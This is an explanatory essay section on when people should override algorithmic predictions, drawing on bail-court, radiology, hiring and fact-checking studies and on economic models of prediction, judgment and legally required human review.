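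### Keeping discretion for the skilled

Even if overrides make decisions worse on average, it may still be worth giving some people discretion. A court can allow overrides where they help and forbid them elsewhere.

Defendants released by high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the rate for those released by low-skill judges was 3.5 points above it. For the overall rate to be 2.4 points above the algorithm's, the high-skill judges must have made about 22 percent of the releases. If the court had let only the high-skill judges override the algorithm, about 100 fewer defendants would have committed misconduct than under the algorithm alone, instead of 750 more.

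That estimate is too favorable, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared. A more cautious estimate assumes, as the researchers do, that the judges' true gaps follow a bell curve. If the average gap is 2.4 points and a tenth of the judges are below zero, the best tenth beat the algorithm by only about 0.9 points. Reserving overrides for them would have prevented misconduct by about 30 defendants in three and a half years. Nearly all of the benefit would come from stopping bad overrides rather than keeping good ones, unless the court also gave its best judges many more cases.

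The court would also have to identify these judges, and Angelova and colleagues consider the estimates for single judges too imprecise to show how each one performs. A judge's past results do predict later ones, but the court has to discount them heavily. A judge with 600 cases, about the average, releases around 500 people, and chance typically moves their misconduct rate by 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Most judges do worse than the algorithm, so one whose record exactly matches it has probably been lucky. Assuming the same bell curve, the best guess is that this judge is really about one point worse than the algorithm. A judge's record would have to be about 1.8 points better than the algorithm's before the court could expect the judge to match it in future. Perhaps three of the 62 judges would have such a record.

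Withdrawing discretion from the judges with the worst records is easier to justify. On the same assumptions, making the worst quarter follow the algorithm would remove more than 40 percent of the total harm. Some judges would fall in that quarter through bad luck, but including them would do little harm, because the algorithm does better than most judges.

A court could instead allow overrides only in certain kinds of cases. It could identify these cases by pooling results from many judges, so it would need less evidence about each judge. Rambachan's work on New York bail and Alur and colleagues' work on bleeding patients suggest that such cases exist. But if people do better in some cases because they know a fact that the score leaves out, recording that fact may be cheaper than paying someone to override. Angelova and colleagues recommend adding to the algorithm the private information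 that skilled judges use.

### Dividing cases between people and the algorithm

Two of the economists who studied radiologists have since used a fact-checking experiment to test how to divide cases between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the American public to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Participants could look things up and earned more for correct answers. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true.

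In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. This let the researchers measure V(x), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing a probability of x. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best rule lets the AI decide whenever that chance is higher than V(x).

When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, it could do no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was nearly certain, people did worse than they would have by copying it. The rule therefore gives people the statements that the AI rates between 33 and 69 percent, and leaves the rest to the AI. The researchers then tried several arrangements on new participants:

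| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

People added something, since dividing the cases between them and the AI was better than letting the AI decide everything. But once the AI had taken the cases where it was confident, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference. The rule for X-rays likewise seldom assigns the same case to both a radiologist and the AI.

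The method predicted the results of most arrangements to within about a percentage point, which matters because no organization can test every possible way of dividing its cases. But it requires outcomes for all the cases, so a court that wanted to estimate V(x) for its judges would first have to solve the problem of selective labels.

### Limits, reasons and training

An employer or court that wants people to keep the final decision can still try to improve their overrides, most simply by limiting how many each person may make. In the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, a limit would mainly restrict the managers with the worst results, but in the bail court it would restrict skilled and unskilled judges alike.

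A limit on overrides could still help if people gave up their weakest ones first, but they would have to know which of their opinions were reliable. The fact-checkers often did not. They were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16 percent of those they rated as certainly true. Professionals may judge their own reliability better, as the radiologists seemed to.

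Another remedy is to require a written reason for each override. This makes overriding more trouble, so people will do it only when they think it is worth the effort. They will drop the bad overrides if they can tell them from the good ones. If their overrides are mostly noise, the rule will reduce how many they make without improving the rest. Kentucky's judges had to give only a brief reason, and they still rejected about half of the recommendations against money bail.

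Discouraging overrides can also backfire. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models decision-makers who treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it. For example, a doctor who fears the consequences of not following recommended procedures may follow one they believe is wrong for the patient. A better argument for written reasons is that they create a record of why each judge departed from the score. A court can use that record to check which reasons predict misconduct, as Meehl wanted to do with clinicians' guesses, although it will still lack outcomes for harsh overrides.

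Training has to address the particular mistake people make. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and their own reading about the right weight. The fact-checkers mostly trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how they used the AI's probability would raise it by only 0.1. Telling the fact-checkers to trust the AI more would therefore not correct their main mistake.

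Angelova and colleagues suggest instructing judges to ignore race and to consider what defendants can afford before setting money bail, and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. They did not test these suggestions. The feedback could make judges stricter, since it would cover only mistaken releases. The researchers also cite work on a forecasting tournament, where the methods that improved people's forecasts worked mainly by reducing noise, not by giving them more information. This is encouraging for courts, because noise seems to be the main problem with the less skilled judges.

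### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

An algorithm could also point out the facts that matter most in a case and leave the conclusion to the person. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, a person has time to read only a few facts about each case, and the algorithm chooses which ones. Unlike a fixed form, which shows the same facts every time, the algorithm can show whatever is unusual about the case, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, and leave out facts that are close to what anyone would have guessed.

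Which facts an algorithm should show depends on how people interpret them. A "sophisticated" reader draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out as well as from what it showed. If a report usually mentions threats to witnesses and this one does not, this reader infers that there was no threat. A "naive" reader takes the facts at face value and assumes that everything else is average. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and that finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computation. They recommend designing for naive readers, because that is easier to compute and a sophisticated reader will usually do at least as well with the result.

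They tested this on data about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, simulating a reader who forms beliefs about a house from a few of its characteristics. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each house reduced the reader's errors by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every house. It even worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because in the basic model the algorithm has all the information that determines the right answer, so it can leave out true facts that would mislead the reader. A bail algorithm doesn't have the information to determine whether the defendant will return to court. The housing exercise also involved no human readers. The approach still has an advantage over a score, because the person can check each fact and combine it with what they know.

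When people make the final decision, the most accurate algorithm may not be the most useful one. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that training an AI for overall accuracy is generally not the best choice when people will combine its predictions with other information. An AI that is very good at the cases people find hard could be worth more to them than one that is slightly more accurate overall.

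### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

Some economists think that better algorithms will make human judgment more valuable. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) gives an early version of the argument. Machine prediction is a substitute for human prediction, so human skill at predicting will be worth less. But judgment, in the narrow sense of deciding how much each outcome matters, complements prediction, so demand for it will rise as prediction gets cheaper. In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) give the example that knowing the chance of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they dislike getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

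*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a person choosing between a safe action, whose payoff is known, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. Prediction identifies the situation. Judgment is the effort of working out what the risky action would be worth in each situation.

An invented example shows why the two can be complements. A patient has one of two types of tumor, with equal chances, and must decide whether to have surgery. For each type, life after surgery would be worth either 10 or 0 to this patient, again with equal chances. Life without surgery is worth 6. A prediction identifies the type of tumor, and judgment means working out what surgery would be worth to this patient for each type. The table shows the average value of the best choice:

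| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 6 | 7 |
| With prediction | 6 | 8 |

Without judgment, surgery is worth 5 on average whichever type the patient has, so the patient refuses it and the prediction is useless. With judgment but no prediction, the patient chooses surgery only if it would be worth 10 for both types, which happens a quarter of the time. With both, the patient chooses surgery whenever it is worth 10 for their actual type, which happens half the time. Prediction therefore doubles the gain from judgment, from 1 to 2.

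Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". If working out the patient's preferences took effort worth more than 2, nobody would do it, and a better prediction would not change the choice. They also find that when many situations are possible, the effect of better prediction on judgment depends greatly on whether the improvement allows the decision to be automated.

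Override studies support the first half of the argument, that human prediction loses value when a machine predicts better. They provide little evidence on the second half, because most were designed to exclude judgment in the narrow sense. For example, studies that compare judges with the algorithm at equal release rates leave out, by design, how many people each judge prefers to release. A judge could predict poorly and still have a wise view of how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

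Some of the other evidence does concern how people weigh outcomes. In Virginia, judges overrode the score to spare young defendants. In Dane County, the comparison between judge and score depended on how bad one considers unnecessary cash bail. At the prices that Angelova and colleagues use, how many people a court jails matters far more than how well it ranks them. Judgment in the narrow sense therefore matters a great deal in these courts, but none of these results shows that it became more valuable when prediction improved.

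The evidence does not show that many people need to exercise judgment. Good judgment may become more valuable while fewer people earn a living from it, because one judgment can be applied to many cases. In the fraud example that Agrawal and colleagues use, a bank has to work out how bad it is to refuse a genuine card payment and to approve a fraudulent one. It can do this once and apply the answer to millions of payments. Kentucky's legislature did something similar when it chose one cutoff for the whole state.

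Whether judgment has to be repeated in every case depends on whose values should count. Two patients with the same tumor may reasonably want different treatments, so someone has to find out what each of them wants. But in bail, the judges' release rates differed widely for similar groups of defendants. If this reflects the judges' different values, a defendant's freedom depends on which judge is on duty, with no clear benefit to the public. Agrawal and colleagues similarly question whether radiologists are the right people to decide what a diagnosis means for a patient's treatment.

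Their model also assumes that only people can judge, on the grounds that an AI could not work out what people value. That assumption is less clear now. The radiology study inferred from radiologists' recommendations how they weighed false alarms against missed diagnoses, and an algorithm could use the same weighting in every later case. But an estimate based on past choices will also reproduce any mistakes people made in those choices.

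Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are more cautious in a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They conclude that whether tools that do mental work complement judgment depends on the type of judgment. The tools always complement the ability to recognize an opportunity to start or improve a process. Override studies cannot measure that ability, because they begin with a case and a choice that someone else has already defined.

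### When the law requires a person

Demand for human decision-makers depends on requirements for human oversight as well as on how well people decide. Angelova and colleagues note that hiring, medicine and bail still require a person to oversee the algorithm and make the final decision. But a rule that people must be able to override an algorithm, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, does not make them good at it. An official who approves everything the algorithm recommends has a q of zero and therefore a value of −c in the formula, but the organization may still have to employ them.

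In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement in which a person made every decision was right 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.9 percent when the AI could decide some cases alone. Requiring a person to make every decision therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and took additional time. In the bail court, the corresponding harm was the 750 additional defendants with misconduct.

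A society may reasonably accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for accountability. A defendant can ask a judge for an explanation, and voters or a higher court can hold the judge responsible. Studies of overrides measure only errors, so g does not include these benefits. The studies can show how much accuracy is lost when a human decides, but not whether accountability is worth the loss. Because the salaries of judges and radiologists may also pay for accountability, they are poor evidence of how much these professionals improve on the algorithm.

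Human review may also be worth paying for because it can catch rare failures, such as a record that belongs to another patient. If review costs $10 a case and catches one such failure in 10,000 cases, it pays for itself only if each failure would have cost at least $100,000. Failures that expensive are plausible in medicine, and an average over ordinary cases could easily miss them. But people are bad at watching for rare failures. The fact-checkers spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain that it was true than when the prediction was completely uncertain, even though human reviewers are supposed to catch the AI's confident errors.

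Liability can further reduce the economic value of human judgment. If the law requires a person to decide but that person risks more blame for overriding the algorithm than for following it, the organization pays for the person's time and gets few of the overrides that could justify the expense.

### When the algorithm can read the file

Information is no longer private to the human decision-maker once the algorithm can use it too. The classic scores used only a few recorded facts, but Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that newer algorithms can also use text, speech, images and video. AI models have already done well with emergency patients' records and recorded job interviews, two sources that once gave people an advantage over a score.

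Agarwal and colleagues estimate how a stronger model changes the best division of work. In a version of their paper from August 2026, they replace GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in the middle of that year, and give it web search. They did not repeat the experiment with people. They assume that people would respond to a given probability just as they did before, whichever model it came from, and calculate the results for 5,000 statements:

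| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-4o, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but their contribution to accuracy would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. A person would have to check about 35 statements to produce one additional correct answer, up from about 20 with GPT-4o. Checking would therefore be worthwhile only if an additional correct answer were worth about 35 times the cost of checking a statement, or more.

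In these calculations, requiring a person to make every decision also lowers accuracy more with the newer model, by 3.7 points compared with 1.6 for the older one. The loss may be larger still, because the database of statements contains errors. When the researchers checked 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label.

These people were amateurs checking facts that anyone could look up. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things that aren't on the internet, so the results may not carry over to medicine. But they show that people can have little to add even when an AI is far from perfect, because their contribution depends on how often they are right in the cases where the AI is unsure.

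The bail court would be a good place to test whether an algorithm can learn what skilled judges know. Judges there generally decide from the written report, so a language model could read nearly everything they know about a case. In a simple version of this test, Angelova and colleagues coded several facts from the reports, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number and warnings about threats, and added them to the model that predicts what high-skill judges will do. These facts closed only about 0.1 points of the 1.7-point gap between the model and the judges, though the estimates are imprecise.

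If the rest of the gap is real, the skilled judges may be noticing details, or combinations of details, that the researchers did not code. A model that reads the whole report might find them too. Some of the judges' results may also come from the treatment and supervision they order, which no prediction would reproduce. In either case, someone has to write the report. A language model can read that a defendant threatened a witness only if a pretrial services officer has found this out and recorded it, and the value of that work does not depend on whether a judge or an algorithm makes the decision.
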